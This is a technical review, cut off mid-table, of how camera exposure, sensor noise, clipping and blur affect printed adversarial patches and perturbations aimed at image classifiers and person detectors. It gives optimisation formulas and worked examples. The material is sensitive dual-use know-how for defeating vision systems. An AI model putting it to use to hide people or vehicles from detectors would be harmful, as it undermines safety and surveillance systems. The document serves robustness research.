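# Modelling the camera in physical adversarial attacks: exposure, sensor noise, blur, image processing and compression

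## From a printed pattern to a network's input

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image or an object, computed to make a neural network give a wrong output. If a network *f* correctly labels the image *x* as *y*, the attacker looks for a perturbation δ such that *f* gives *x* + δ a label other than *y*. Finding δ resembles training a network, except that the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels. To do this, the attacker uses the gradient, which lists how fast and in which direction the network's error changes as each pixel changes.

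In a digital attack, the altered file goes straight into the network. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022) divides a physical attack into four steps: the attacker computes the pattern, the attacker manufactures it, a camera or other sensor captures it, and the network makes an error on the captured data. Researchers have put such patterns on clothing, cars and road signs. The camera blurs the pattern, clips its brightest parts, adds noise and changes its colours, so a pattern that worked as a file may no longer work as a photograph.

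### Faint perturbations and patches

A faint perturbation slightly changes every pixel in an image. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) used such perturbations in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, an early test of whether adversarial images survive printing and photography. Their simplest method computes *X* + ε·sign(∇*J*), which shifts each pixel by ε in the direction that raises the network's error *J*. They kept ε at 16 or below on a scale of 0 to 255, so that viewers would see only slight noise, if any.

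An adversarial patch stays within one region and can look like anything. Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, optimised garish patches for posters and sweatshirts to hide people from a person detector. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, printed a 1,189 by 841 millimetre patch for a car roof.

The camera affects the two differently because it can change pixel values by about as much as a faint perturbation does. Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, photographed an unchanging laboratory scene every 30 seconds with a stereo camera, a phone and a dashboard camera. From one photograph to the next, 78% of the pixels changed on average, and the pixel that changed most moved by about 75 levels. Faint perturbations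 can survive some of this variation, since random changes tend to cancel across an image while the adversarial changes all push the network's output in the same direction. Denoising and compression are a more direct threat because both are designed to remove fine, low-contrast detail.

A patch has more contrast than it needs, but strong light can turn its bright areas plain white, and distance shrinks it until only the coarse shapes remain. In *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues attribute the failure of many patches at medium and long range mainly to simulations that only scale the pattern down. The simulated images look less like real photographs as distance grows.

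### The capture chain

*SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024), a systematisation of research on autonomous vehicle cameras, describes the path of an image in four layers: physical world, sensor, data preparation and application. The following sequence traces the light through those layers.

| Stage | What it does | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | The pattern reflects part of the light that falls on it towards the camera. | Physical world |
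| Lens | The lens focuses the light and blurs it slightly, and an anti-aliasing filter often blurs it further to prevent false stripes. | Sensor |
| Exposure | Shutter time and gain determine which brightness counts as white, and anything brighter clips. | Sensor, often under the control of later layers |
| Colour filter and sensor | Each pixel measures light of one colour, with random error from the arrival of photons (shot noise) and from the electronics (read noise). | Sensor |
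| RAW image | The readings leave the sensor as numbers, one colour value per pixel. | Sensor to data preparation |
| Image signal processor (ISP) | The ISP fills in the missing colour values (demosaicing), reduces noise and corrects colour and tone. | Data preparation |
| Compression | An encoder discards detail that people rarely notice. | Data preparation |
| Resizing | Software scales the picture to the size that the network accepts. | Data preparation or application |
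| Network | The network classifies the image or draws boxes around the objects it detects. | Application |

The camera pipeline in a car on the road has more steps than these. Kühr and colleagues list operations that run on the sensor chip, including correcting defective pixels, merging several exposures into one high-dynamic-range image, tone mapping and a first round of denoising. The sensor then sends its data to the ISP, which may be on the same device as the network or on a separate one. Manufacturers choose their own algorithms for both the sensor and the ISP, so an attacker who knows the network perfectly may know little about the camera that supplies its input.

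Colour filters also vary between cameras. The common Bayer filter repeats a block of one red, one blue and two green pixels. Some automotive cameras use one red and three clear pixels instead, and a pattern that relies on the contrast between green and blue could almost disappear on them. Software adjusts exposure and gain based on earlier frames, so a patch's appearance depends partly on what else the camera has in view. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) identifies resizing, which happens after the camera has finished, as a step that invariably weakens the adversarial signal.

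Researchers have covered this chain unevenly. Kühr and colleagues reviewed 42 security papers, assigned five to the data preparation layer, and found no attack or defence that considers the colour filter. Yet Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021), in *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, showed that an ISP can destroy, amplify or create an adversarial pattern. They built perturbations that fool a classifier behind one ISP but not an identical classifier behind another.

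### Optimising a pattern through the chain

A pattern computed for one fixed image tends to fail once the viewpoint or the light changes. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced what has become the usual remedy, expectation over transformation (EOT), which optimises the pattern for its average success over randomly drawn transformations. With each transformation split into a geometric part *g* and a capture model *c*, the objective for a pattern *p* is

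$$\min_{p}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,g,\,c}\Big[\,L\big(f(c(g(p,x))),\,y^{*}\big)\Big] \;+\; \lambda R(p)$$

Here *x* is a scene, and *g* puts the pattern into it at a random size, angle and position (and, strictly, under random light). The capture model *c* simulates the camera, and *f* is the network under attack. The loss *L* is small when *f* gives the output *y*\* that the attacker wants. 𝔼 is the average over all the random draws, and *R*, with weight λ, penalises patterns that are too conspicuous, too rough or outside the printer's range of colours. Against a detector, *L* can be built from the detector's scores for the presence of a person. Wu and colleagues penalise any score above −1, although only a positive score counts as a detection, which leaves a margin in case the patch later loses some of its effect.

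Nobody can compute the average exactly, so the optimiser estimates its gradient by sampling. At each step it draws *n* scenes, geometries and camera settings, runs the pattern through each, and averages the *n* gradients:

$$\nabla_p \,\mathbb{E}[L] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_p\, L\big(f(c_i(g_i(p,x_i))),\,y^{*}\big)$$

The optimiser adds the gradient of the penalty, moves *p* a small step in the opposite direction and draws again. It handles random noise by drawing a noise image, adding it, and holding it fixed while differentiating. Athalye and colleagues averaged over batches of 40 views for their three-dimensional objects, and reused up to 80% of each batch in the next step to save rendering time.

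Their simple capture model scaled overall brightness by a factor between 0.5 and 2 and each colour channel by a factor between 0.7 and 1.3, shifted both by up to 0.15, and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. It did not include blur, demosaicing or compression. Even so, a classifier identified their 3D-printed turtle as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. Much of the later work uses a similar model. *AdvScene* (2026) lists rotation, scaling, translation, perspective and brightness as typical EOT transformations, and only brightness relates to the camera.

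EOT guarantees nothing for conditions outside the chosen distribution. But simulating more effects widens that distribution, which generally requires a larger perturbation, and Athalye and colleagues point out that a wide enough distribution makes the attack impossible. When Wu and colleagues added simulated crumpling of cloth, their patches performed worse even on real clothes, apparently because the optimisation had become too hard.

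The method also needs a usable gradient through every stage. By the chain rule, the gradient that reaches the pattern is a product of the derivatives of all the stages, so if one stage has a derivative of zero, no gradient passes through it to the pattern. Rounding is the simplest example. If a pixel has the value 153.2, the camera rounds it to 153. Raising the value to 153.3 still gives 153, so the derivative is zero and the optimiser doesn't change the pixel, even though raising it by 0.4 would change the output to 154. Clipping has the same effect on a pixel that is already above the sensor's maximum.

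The maker of a hardware ISP keeps its algorithms secret, as Phan and colleagues note, so an outsider can feed in images and see the outputs but cannot differentiate the steps between. For rounding, attackers use substitutes such as the straight-through estimator, which rounds exactly in the forward pass and treats rounding as the identity when computing gradients. For the ISP, they train a neural network, called a proxy network, to imitate the device and compute gradients through that network instead.

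### Destruction rate and attack success rate

To measure how often a transformation undoes an attack, Kurakin and colleagues defined the destruction rate:

$$d=\frac{\sum_{k} C(X_k,y_k)\;\overline{C(X_k^{adv},y_k)}\;C(T(X_k^{adv}),y_k)}{\sum_{k} C(X_k,y_k)\;\overline{C(X_k^{adv},y_k)}}$$

*C* is 1 if the network classifies the image correctly and 0 otherwise, and the bar swaps 0 and 1. *T* is the transformation, for instance printing the image and photographing the print. Suppose the network recognises 80 of 100 images, and the perturbation makes it fail on 60 of those 80. If it recognises 15 of the 60 again in the photographs of their prints, the destruction rate is 15/60, or 25%. The 20 images that it did not recognise before the perturbation are not counted.

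The formula does not account for whether the network still recognises a clean image after the same transformation. With a camera so badly out of focus that the network recognised nothing, the destruction rate would be zero even if no trace of the perturbation remained.

For patches, researchers more often report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attack produces the intended error. The rate depends on which errors count. In the turtle experiment, the classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82% of photographs, gave another wrong label in 16%, and was correct in 2%, so the success rate is 82% if the attacker wanted a rifle and 98% if any error counts. For detectors, *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*, by Wei, Wang and colleagues, uses 1 − TP′/TP, where TP is the number of people correctly detected without the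 attack and TP′ the number with it. A patch of random noise scores 7.3% on this measure in simulation, so a low score is hard to interpret without such a control. Wu and colleagues count a full success only when the detector draws no box, and a partial one when the box covers less than half of the person.

### The gap and the camera's share of it

The digital-to-physical gap is the difference between an attack's success in simulation and its success in front of a real camera. Biton and colleagues measured this gap in detector confidence rather than success rate, using five objects and two detectors. Average confidence was 0.97 without a patch, 0.66 with the patch pasted in digitally, and 0.90 with the same patch printed and stuck on the object. With an industrial printer and a camera half a metre away, the printed patch lowered confidence by less than a quarter as much as the digital one.

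Simulation often ranks attacks incorrectly, so the gap between simulated and physical results is not a fixed reduction in effectiveness. Woo and Lee found that patches laid around a car were most effective in simulation, but a patch on the roof was most effective in the real photographs. Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, printed and scanned 144,000 faint perturbations of ballot images. Perturbations with a cap on the change to any single pixel were among the most effective digitally. After printing and scanning, they were less effective than perturbations with a cap on either the summed change or its root-sum-square, depending on the classifier.

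Printing, lighting, viewpoint and camera all contribute to the gap, and most experiments change them together. *TRAP* (2026), which studies patches against models that control robots, reports a pronounced gap and corrects for it with a small network trained on a colour chart and a photograph of its printout. The network fits the combined error from printer, light and camera, so it cannot isolate the contribution of each. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) lists the renderer, the printer and the difference between an indoor model car and a real vehicle as possible causes that its data cannot separate. Its physical sample was too small to establish that a gap existed.

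Wei and colleagues photographed the same scenes with two cameras and four phones. The success rate of AdvPatch, an early patch against person detectors, ranged from 0% to 35% across the devices. Because the print and the scene were the same, the camera is the likely reason for the spread, though with 20 photographs per device, some of it will be due to chance. Comparing devices also misses any reduction in the attack's success that all cameras cause equally.

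Wu and colleagues printed photographs of people, attached small paper patches to these "paper dolls" and photographed them. The patches worked only slightly better than on full-size posters and much worse than in simulation. Since the prints looked faithful, the team concluded by elimination that the imaging process, meaning the camera's processing, pixelation and compression, was the main cause of the gap. This conclusion rests on 20 images and assumes that the printer was accurate. Biton and colleagues attributed more of the gap to printing because they found that 99% of pixels differed between a digital patch and its printed version. But they also viewed the print through a camera, so their figure includes any changes the camera made.

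Viewpoint seems the easiest part to simulate. Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, varied one condition at a time and found that rotation and size affected a patch in much the same way in simulation and in front of a camera, but brightness and hue affected it differently. The parts that simulation handles badly are therefore the light and the camera's response to it. It remains to find out which of the camera's effects do the most to destroy a pattern, and whether including them in *c* yields patterns that work better in front of a real camera.

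## Exposure, clipping and sensor noise

While the shutter is open, light frees electrons in each pixel of the sensor, and the electronics convert their charge into a number. That number always contains some random error, which can hide a faint perturbation. It also has a maximum, so the brighter half of a patch can come out plain white.

### From light to a number

Suppose that Φ photons reach a pixel each second, the shutter stays open for *t* seconds, and the pixel converts a share η of the photons into electrons. The expected number of electrons is

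$$\mu=\eta\,\Phi\,t$$

The lens aperture affects Φ. *DiffPhysCam* (Chen, Batagoda and Negrut, 2025), a differentiable camera simulator, divides the light by the square of the f-number, so f/4 admits a quarter as much as f/2. It also adds dark current, the electrons that heat releases even without light, which build up with exposure time.

Photons arrive at random, so the actual count *S* follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. A pixel that expects 1,800 electrons is typically off by √1,800, or about 42. This is shot noise, and better electronics cannot remove it. The readout circuit adds an error *R*, the read noise, which is roughly Gaussian and equally large in dark and bright pixels. An amplifier then multiplies the result by a gain *K*, which rises with the camera's ISO setting. Finally, the converter clips whatever lies outside its range and rounds the rest:

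$$S\sim\mathrm{Poisson}(\mu),\qquad R\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma_R^2),\qquad z=\mathrm{round}\Big(\min\big(z_{\max},\,\max(0,\;K(S+R))\big)\Big)$$

Some read noise arises after the amplifier, so it does not grow with the gain. *Learnability Enhancement for Low-light Raw Denoising* (2022) therefore splits read noise into a part that arises before the amplifier and a part that arises after it.

For a pixel that does not clip, let *x* = *K*μ be the value without noise. The variances of the independent errors add up to

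$$\mathrm{Var}(z)\approx K^2\mu+K^2\sigma_R^2+\tfrac{1}{12}=Kx+\big(K^2\sigma_R^2+\tfrac{1}{12}\big)$$

where 1/12 is the variance of a rounding error that is equally likely to fall anywhere within one step. The variance is a straight line in the signal, with the gain as its slope and the read noise in its intercept. EMVA, the European trade association for machine vision, bases part of its camera test standard on this line. A tester plots variance against mean, and the lower 70% of the plot has to be straight before the standard's parameters can give an accurate description of the camera.

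Brooks, Mildenhall and colleagues, in *Unprocessing Images for Learned Raw Denoising*, put the same line on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\sigma^2=\lambda_{\text{read}}+\lambda_{\text{shot}}\,x$$

"Unprocessing Images for Learned Raw Denoising" creates training data for a denoising network by reversing the steps of a camera's processing on ordinary photographs and adding noise to the resulting RAW images. To match a set of real RAW photographs, it draws the shot-noise parameter λ_shot from between 0.0001 and 0.012. On this scale, λ_shot is one divided by the number of electrons at white, so the range runs from 10,000 electrons down to about 80. It draws the read-noise parameter λ_read from a distribution that depends on λ_shot, because a higher gain raises both.

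### How well the equation fits

In *Modeling and Estimation of Signal-Dependent and Correlated Noise*, Azzari, Borges and Foi (2018) tested the line on a phone sensor. They took 30 RAW images of a still scene at ISO 1250 and computed how much each pixel varied from frame to frame. They also estimated the line from a single frame, which gave a slope of 0.0043 and an intercept of 0.00006.

| Mean brightness (0 to 1) | Variance across the 30 frames | Variance on the line |
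|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| 0.3 | 0.0014 | 0.0014 |
| 0.7 | 0.0029 | 0.0031 |
| 0.95 | 0.0024 | 0.0042 |

The line fits well until clipping begins. At a brightness of 0.95, noise would push many readings past white, but the converter clips them to white, so the variance falls. The slope also implies that white corresponded to only about 230 electrons, which shows how little light a small phone pixel collects at a high ISO.

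All 30 frames share one camera setting, so they do not test how noise changes with gain. Chen and colleagues' exposure model closely matched a real camera over 216 combinations of shutter time, aperture and ISO, but their noise measurements from different settings did not fall on one line. They calibrated the noise at a single setting and then adjusted it by eye.

The equation also treats every pixel's error as independent. Azzari and colleagues note that charge can leak between neighbouring pixels, which makes their errors similar. *Noise Flow* (2019) notes that the model omits fixed-pattern noise, the differences between pixels that stay the same from frame to frame. Wei, Fu and colleagues (2020), in *A Physics-based Noise Formation Model for Extreme Low-light Raw Denoising*, find that other electronic noise also matters, especially in near darkness.

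### Passing gradients through the noise

A Poisson draw is a whole number, so an optimiser cannot differentiate it with respect to μ. The usual solution is to replace the Poisson distribution with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance. Azzari and colleagues show that the two already look fairly similar at a mean of five electrons. Shot and read noise then merge into one term:

$$n=\mu+\sqrt{\mu+\sigma_R^2}\;\xi,\qquad \xi\sim\mathcal N(0,1),\qquad \frac{\partial n}{\partial\mu}=1+\frac{\xi}{2\sqrt{\mu+\sigma_R^2}}$$

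With the drawn ξ held fixed at a typical value of 1, the derivative is about 1.01 for 1,800 electrons and about 1.1 for 18. The gradient therefore passes through almost unchanged, and an attacker who ignores the second term loses little except in very dim scenes.

### A faint perturbation against the noise

In this example, a pixel can hold at most 10,000 electrons, its full well, and a full pixel is recorded as white. Mid-grey reflects about 18% as much light as white, so it produces about 1,800 electrons. The read noise is 3 electrons.

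Attackers usually state the size of a perturbation in encoded pixel values, after a curve has brightened the dark tones. With the standard curve that Brooks and colleagues use, the encoded value is *v* = *x*^(1/2.2), so mid-grey becomes 0.459, or level 117 of 255. The slope of the inverse curve at that point is 2.2 × 0.459^1.2 = 0.863. A change of 8/255 in the encoded image therefore corresponds to 0.863 × 8/255 = 0.0271 of full scale, or 271 electrons. The noise is √(1,800 + 9), or about 43 electrons, so in good light the perturbation is more than six times as strong as the noise in a single pixel.

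At one hundredth of the light, mid-grey yields 18 electrons. The printed perturbation still changes the reflected light by 15%, which is now 2.7 electrons, and the noise is √(18 + 9), or 5.2 electrons. In any one pixel, the noise is about twice as large as the perturbation.

But a network combines many pixels. If it averages 256 of them, each multiplied by the sign of the perturbation at that pixel, the perturbation stays at 2.7 electrons and the noise falls by a factor of √256 = 16, to 0.32 electrons. The perturbation is then about eight times as strong as the noise. The noise falls this much only if the errors are independent, so noise that neighbouring pixels share weakens the effect.

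The phone sensor that Azzari and colleagues measured lies between these two cases. At ISO 1250, its noise at mid-grey is about 0.029 of full scale, slightly more than the perturbation's 0.027.

A patch has far more contrast. In the dim scene, an area that reflects 80% as much light as white yields 80 electrons per pixel, and an area that reflects 4% yields 4. That difference is about eight times the noise in the brighter area, even before any averaging, so sensor noise alone should rarely defeat a large patch.

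Noise makes rounding less harmful. Without noise, the camera records every true value of 153.2 as 153. With noise of one level or more, it sometimes records 152, 154 or 155, and the average over many pixels is close to 153.2. Rounding is therefore much more of a problem for the optimiser than for the finished pattern.

### Clipping

Photographers measure exposure in stops, and each stop doubles the light. An overexposure of 2.5 stops multiplies the electron count by 2^2.5, or 5.66. Every pixel that would have exceeded 1/5.66 of full scale, about 18%, now reaches the maximum. Mid-grey would need 10,200 electrons, but the pixel holds only 10,000, so mid-grey turns white. In the encoded image, every level from 116 upwards, more than half of the scale, becomes 255.

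Averaging cannot undo this, because all the clipped pixels have the same value. The three colour channels clip separately. A print that reflects 60% of the red light, 30% of the green and 5% of the blue looks orange. Overexposing the image by two stops raises these values to 240%, 120% and 20%. The camera records them as 100%, 100% and 20%, so the print looks yellow.

The optimiser gets no gradient from a clipped pixel. Making the pixel much darker might bring the pattern back, but a gradient only measures the effect of very small changes.

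Random noise lets some gradient through a clipped pixel only when the noise pulls the value below the maximum, which is rare unless the pixel is barely overexposed. Near the full scale of 10,000 electrons, the noise is about 100 electrons, or 1%, so a pixel with enough light for 10,300 electrons escapes clipping in fewer than two noise draws in a thousand.

Drawing the exposure at random works better. In the darker draws, a bright pixel stays below the maximum value, so its gradient passes. In the overexposed draws, only the dark tones influence the network. Over many steps, this should favour patterns that keep some of their contrast in the dark tones.

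Some cameras reduce clipping by merging several exposures. *AdaptiveAE* (2025), a method for choosing such exposures, starts from three frames two stops apart. The darkest frame keeps detail that is clipped in the middle one.

### What attack papers simulate

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, hid people from a detector with a cardboard patch about 40 centimetres wide. During optimisation they rotated the patch by up to 20 degrees, scaled it, added random noise and changed its brightness and contrast at random. They do not state the strength of the noise, brightness or contrast changes. A brightness change adds a constant to every encoded pixel value, and a contrast change multiplies the encoded values.

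*Invisible Perturbations* (2020), an attack that uses flickering light, similarly multiplies the brightness by a random factor and gives each colour channel its own random scale and shift. *AdvScene* lists sensing noise among the things a physical patch must withstand, but does not include noise in its list of common EOT transformations.

Scaling encoded pixel values is a reasonable way to model a change in exposure. On the standard encoding curve, multiplying the light by *k* multiplies every encoded value by *k*^(1/2.2), as long as nothing clips. The brightness factors of 0.5 to 2 that Athalye and colleagues used therefore correspond to about 2.2 stops in either direction.

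Gaussian noise of equal strength everywhere is also a fair approximation after encoding. Shot noise grows with the square root of the signal, and the encoding curve, which is close to a square root, compresses the bright tones by almost the same amount. In the example with 10,000 electrons, the noise in the encoded image is 1.4 levels in a dark tone (2% of full scale), 1.3 at mid-grey and 1.2 in a bright tone (80%). Noise of this size would by itself change roughly three quarters of all pixel values from one frame to the next, which is consistent with Biton and colleagues' observation that most pixels changed between photographs of the same scene.

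At one hundredth of the light, the noise at mid-grey rises to about 15 levels, still below the maximum of about 25 that Athalye and colleagues simulated. Attack papers thus often simulate enough noise. Their main errors are sampling noise and brightness independently, although exposure determines both, and simulating too little overexposure for large areas to clip.

Thys and colleagues also add the noise only to the patch, before pasting it into the photograph. A real sensor adds noise to the whole frame, including the person the detector is meant to detect.

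We can't tell from their results whether the noise and brightness changes helped. They compared detections with those on the original images, which they counted as 100%. The detector still found 87% of the people with a patch of random noise and 26% with their best patch. This test was digital and used the same random transformations as training. For the printed patch, they provide only video footage and say that it seems to work quite well.

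Their penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels probably does protect against noise. It favours larger areas of even colour, which survive noise because a network can average over them.

### Auto-exposure

Most cameras automatically adjust the shutter time and gain to keep the picture from being too dark or too bright. From noon to dusk, the picture's average brightness may therefore stay much the same while its noise rises. Attack simulations instead vary the brightness at random and add noise that is unrelated to the light level.

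A patch can still come out too bright or too dark. If a poster hangs in the sun and most of the view is in shade, the camera exposes for the shade and the poster clips. An attacker can rarely predict the exposure exactly. Brooks and colleagues describe auto-exposure algorithms as proprietary "black boxes" that are hard to reverse engineer.

In dim light the camera has to choose between a longer shutter time, which blurs anything that moves, and a higher gain, which amplifies the noise along with the signal. Suppose that in good light the camera from the worked example needs 1/1,000 of a second at ISO 100. At one hundredth of the light it has these options, among others, for an object that crosses the picture at 200 pixels per second:

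| Shutter time | ISO | Electrons at mid-grey | Perturbation of 8/255 relative to noise, per pixel | Movement during the exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 s | 10,000 | 18 | 0.5 | 0.2 pixels |
| 1/100 s | 1,000 | 180 | 2.0 | 2 pixels |
| 1/10 s | 100 | 1,800 | 6.4 | 20 pixels |

All three pictures are equally bright. With the short exposure, the noise is twice as strong as a faint perturbation. With the long exposure, the noise hardly matters, but movement blurs fine detail over 20 pixels.

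Real captures show the same trade-off. *Robust Scene Inference under Noise-Blur Dual Corruptions* (2022) uses photographs of moving scenes taken by four synchronised cameras at different exposure times. The short exposures had severe noise and the long ones had motion blur. An object detector produced false detections and inaccurate boxes on the individual exposures, even without any attack. *Camera Exposure Control for Robust Robot Vision with Noise-Aware Image Quality Assessment* (2019) reports that most robot vision systems rely on the camera's built-in auto-exposure or on a fixed exposure time set by the user.

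A capture model that reflects this would first sample the light level, then work out a shutter time and gain from it, and then compute blur, noise and clipping. *AdaptiveAE* applies motion blur before noise because movement changes how many photons each pixel receives. Adding the noise before the blur smooths the noise away and makes long exposures look cleaner than they are.

### A patch under changing light

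Schack and colleagues tested how lighting affects printed patches. They set up an indoor scene with a bottle, a cup, a potted plant in a vase, a tennis racket, a spoon and a picture of a person, and lit it with a lamp of adjustable brightness and colour. Their "global" patch can sit anywhere in the scene and is meant to suppress all detections by YOLOv3, a widely used detector. Their "local" patch overlaps one object and is meant to hide it from YOLOv5, a later version. They used a 720p webcam for most of the work and repeated the brightness and colour tests with a 1080p webcam.

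For the global patch, they report mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 1 for how completely and accurately the detector finds the objects, so a low mAP means the patch works.

They varied the light from 4 to 61 lux and kept the exposure time fixed, so the camera could not compensate and bright light would overexpose the picture, as can happen with a car's camera. The printed global patch worked in dim and normal light but lost its effect once the picture began to clip, and the mAP rose to that of the same scene without a patch. The detector could still find the objects, so the overexposure had destroyed the patch but not the objects around it. The digital copy of the patch worked equally well across the whole brightness range.

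These results are consistent with clipping. The light increases about fourfold, or two stops, from 15 to 61 lux. If a camera was exposed correctly for 15 lux and kept the same settings, everything above 25% of full scale at 15 lux would clip at 61 lux.

The local patch, by contrast, mostly worked better in bright light. The detector's confidence in the person fell from 0.63 at 4 lux to 0.01 at 61 lux, and its confidence in the bottle fell from 0.37 to zero. The patch weakened only on the tennis racket, where confidence rose from zero at 6 lux to 0.71 at 61 lux. Schack and colleagues suggest that the local patch caught fewer bright spots and so clipped less, and they call for more tests. Their figures for the local patch include no measurements of the bare objects at each light level, so some of the fall in confidence may have occurred because overexposed objects are harder to recognise even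 without a patch.

Colour produced a larger mismatch. Under a coloured lamp, the mAP with the printed patch was 0.40. To simulate the lamp, Schack and colleagues trained a small network to find the changes in brightness, contrast, hue and saturation that best matched an ordinary picture of the scene to one taken under the lamp. With these changes, the digital version gave an mAP of 0.14, so the simulation greatly overstated the patch's effectiveness. The network was trained on only 28 images, and even its best match differed clearly from the real picture.

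This comparison overstates the effect of colour because the digital tests used the original patch file, while the printed patch had paler colours and softer edges from the start. Comparing the printed patch with itself under different lamps avoids the problem. The printed patch failed at hues between 200 and 300 degrees, roughly blue to purple, while the detector's performance without a patch stayed steady. The local patch hid the bottle almost completely at every tested hue from 43 to 197 degrees, but at 223 degrees the detector's confidence was back at 0.5.

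A likely reason is that coloured light removes information that a digital change of hue preserves. Under a blue lamp the red and green channels receive little light, so two colours that differ mainly in red and green look almost the same. A digital hue shift moves every colour around the colour wheel and keeps them distinct. Schack and colleagues instead point to the complicated way materials reflect light, and to a lack of red and violet pictures in the detector's training data.

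They also ran a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail, over digital images of the scene. Under strong filtering, the detector's score was the same with and without a simulated version of the printed patch. The patch lowered the score only when the filter let enough detail through. They did not repeat this test with a camera, so the results do not show how much lens blur would have the same effect.

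The study covers one indoor scene, two patches on ordinary paper and two older detectors, without movement, weather or daylight. The fixed exposure is the main limit on how far the clipping result generalises, because a phone normally adjusts its exposure. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested 30 printed patches, photographed with an iPhone at five light levels, and found that they could still fool an undefended detector. Clipping is therefore a problem for the attack mainly when auto-exposure is off or the patch is much brighter than its surroundings. Schack and colleagues also did not optimise a patch with overexposure in its capture model, so their experiment does not show whether such a patch would have worked in the bright light.

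## Blur, motion and downscaling

Blur replaces each pixel with an average of its surroundings, which weakens fine detail and sometimes removes it entirely. Noise, by contrast, leaves the average over many pixels almost unchanged, so a network can still detect a pattern beneath it.

### Point-spread functions

A perfect camera would record a distant street lamp as a single bright pixel. A real camera spreads the light over several pixels, and the shape of the resulting spot is the point-spread function (PSF). Let *h*(*a*, *b*) be the share of a point's light that lands *a* pixels to the right of its proper place and *b* pixels below it. The blurred image *B* is then the sum of the spots from all points of the sharp image *S*:

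$$B(i,j)=\sum_{a}\sum_{b}h(a,b)\,S(i-a,\,j-b),\qquad \sum_{a,b}h(a,b)=1$$

This operation is a convolution, written *B* = *h* \* *S*. It is linear, and the derivative of a blurred pixel with respect to a sharp one is the weight in *h* that connects them, so blur does not cause the gradient problems that rounding and clipping do. Backpropagation applies the same kernel in mirror image, which blurs the gradient too. The optimiser therefore receives almost no signal about detail that the camera would remove, and mainly adjusts coarser shapes.

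Defocus spreads a point into a disc, the circle of confusion. For a lens with an opening of diameter *A* and a focal length of *F* pixels, focused at distance *s*, a point at distance *d* becomes a disc about

$$c\approx F A\left|\frac{1}{s}-\frac{1}{d}\right|$$

pixels wide. With *F* = 1,000, focus at 2 metres and a patch at 4 metres, a phone-sized opening of 2.5 millimetres gives a disc of 0.6 pixels. A 25 millimetre opening gives 6 pixels, so defocus is mainly a problem with large lenses.

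Steady motion blurs a point into a line of equal weights. Vibration produces a line with larger weights at its ends, because a vibrating sensor spends most of its time near the turning points. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026), an attack on video object-tracking software, simulates this vibration by averaging ten shifted copies of the frame. This method is accurate enough and easy to differentiate.

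Discs and Gaussian kernels only approximate the blur of a real lens. *Realistic Compound-Lens Defocus Blur Synthesis* (Lee, Kim and Cho, 2026) computes point spread functions (PSFs) for 700 photographic lens designs by tracing rays through the glass and simulating diffraction. The PSF depends on the lens, the focus setting, the object's distance and its position in the picture. One kernel is usually enough for a small flat patch, but an attacker who does not know the lens has to draw the kernel's width at random.

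### Blurring light instead of pixel values

Blur happens while light is falling on the sensor, before the camera applies its tone curve. A capture model that starts from a finished photograph *v* should therefore undo the curve, blur, and apply the curve again:

$$v_{\text{blurred}}=\big(h * v^{2.2}\big)^{1/2.2}$$

If fine stripes reflect 4% and 80% as much light as white and blur merges them, the sensor receives the average, 42%, which the curve encodes as level 172 of 255. In a sharp finished photograph, the stripes have levels 59 and 230, and blurring those values gives about 145. Blurring the finished photograph instead of the light therefore makes the merged area 27 levels too dark.

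The same shortcut is off by only about 0.3 levels for a perturbation of 8 levels either side of mid-grey, so the mistake matters for patches but hardly at all for faint perturbations. *Deblur-NeRF* (2021), a method for reconstructing 3D scenes from blurry photographs, also places the problem in high-contrast regions.

To create training data for deblurring networks, *Rethinking Blur Synthesis for Deep Real-World Image Deblurring* (2022) models a blurred photograph by averaging many sharp RAW frames and passing the result through the ISP. Averaging finished frames would be correct only if the ISP were linear. Rim, Kim and colleagues (2022) point out in *Realistic Blur Synthesis for Learning Image Deblurring* that averaging in RAW is equivalent to averaging in linear colour, because a linear transformation connects the two. An attacker can therefore simulate the blur itself in linear colour,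 without returning to RAW.

Rim and colleagues also built a camera in which two sensors shared one lens. One sensor took a blurred picture over 0.1 seconds while the other took nine sharp ones of 0.005 seconds each. The researchers name four main differences between real blur and an average of sharp frames: gaps between the frames, saturated pixels, noise and the ISP.

The capture model should blur the image before clipping it, because the order affects how patches look in strong light. If a white stripe sends the sensor 1.8 times as much light as it can record, and the dark stripe beside it sends 0.1 times, blurring them together gives 0.95, which is almost white. Clipping the white stripe to 1 before blurring gives 0.55, a light grey. Blurring before clipping is impossible to do exactly for the background photograph, since its bright areas have already clipped. Rim and colleagues made up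 for the missing light by brightening such areas by a random amount. For the patch, the attacker can compute the unclipped values from the amount of light it reflects, which they know.

### A walking person

A person with a patterned shirt walks across the view at 1.4 metres per second, 4 metres from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. During an exposure of 1/60 of a second, the person moves 23 millimetres, and the image moves

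$$L=\frac{1000\times 1.4}{4\times 60}\approx 5.8\ \text{pixels}$$

For vertical stripes whose brightness varies as a sine wave with a period of *P* pixels, averaging over a length *L* leaves this share of the contrast:

$$m(P)=\left|\frac{\sin(\pi L/P)}{\pi L/P}\right|$$

| Period in the image | Period on the shirt | Contrast left |
|---|---|---|
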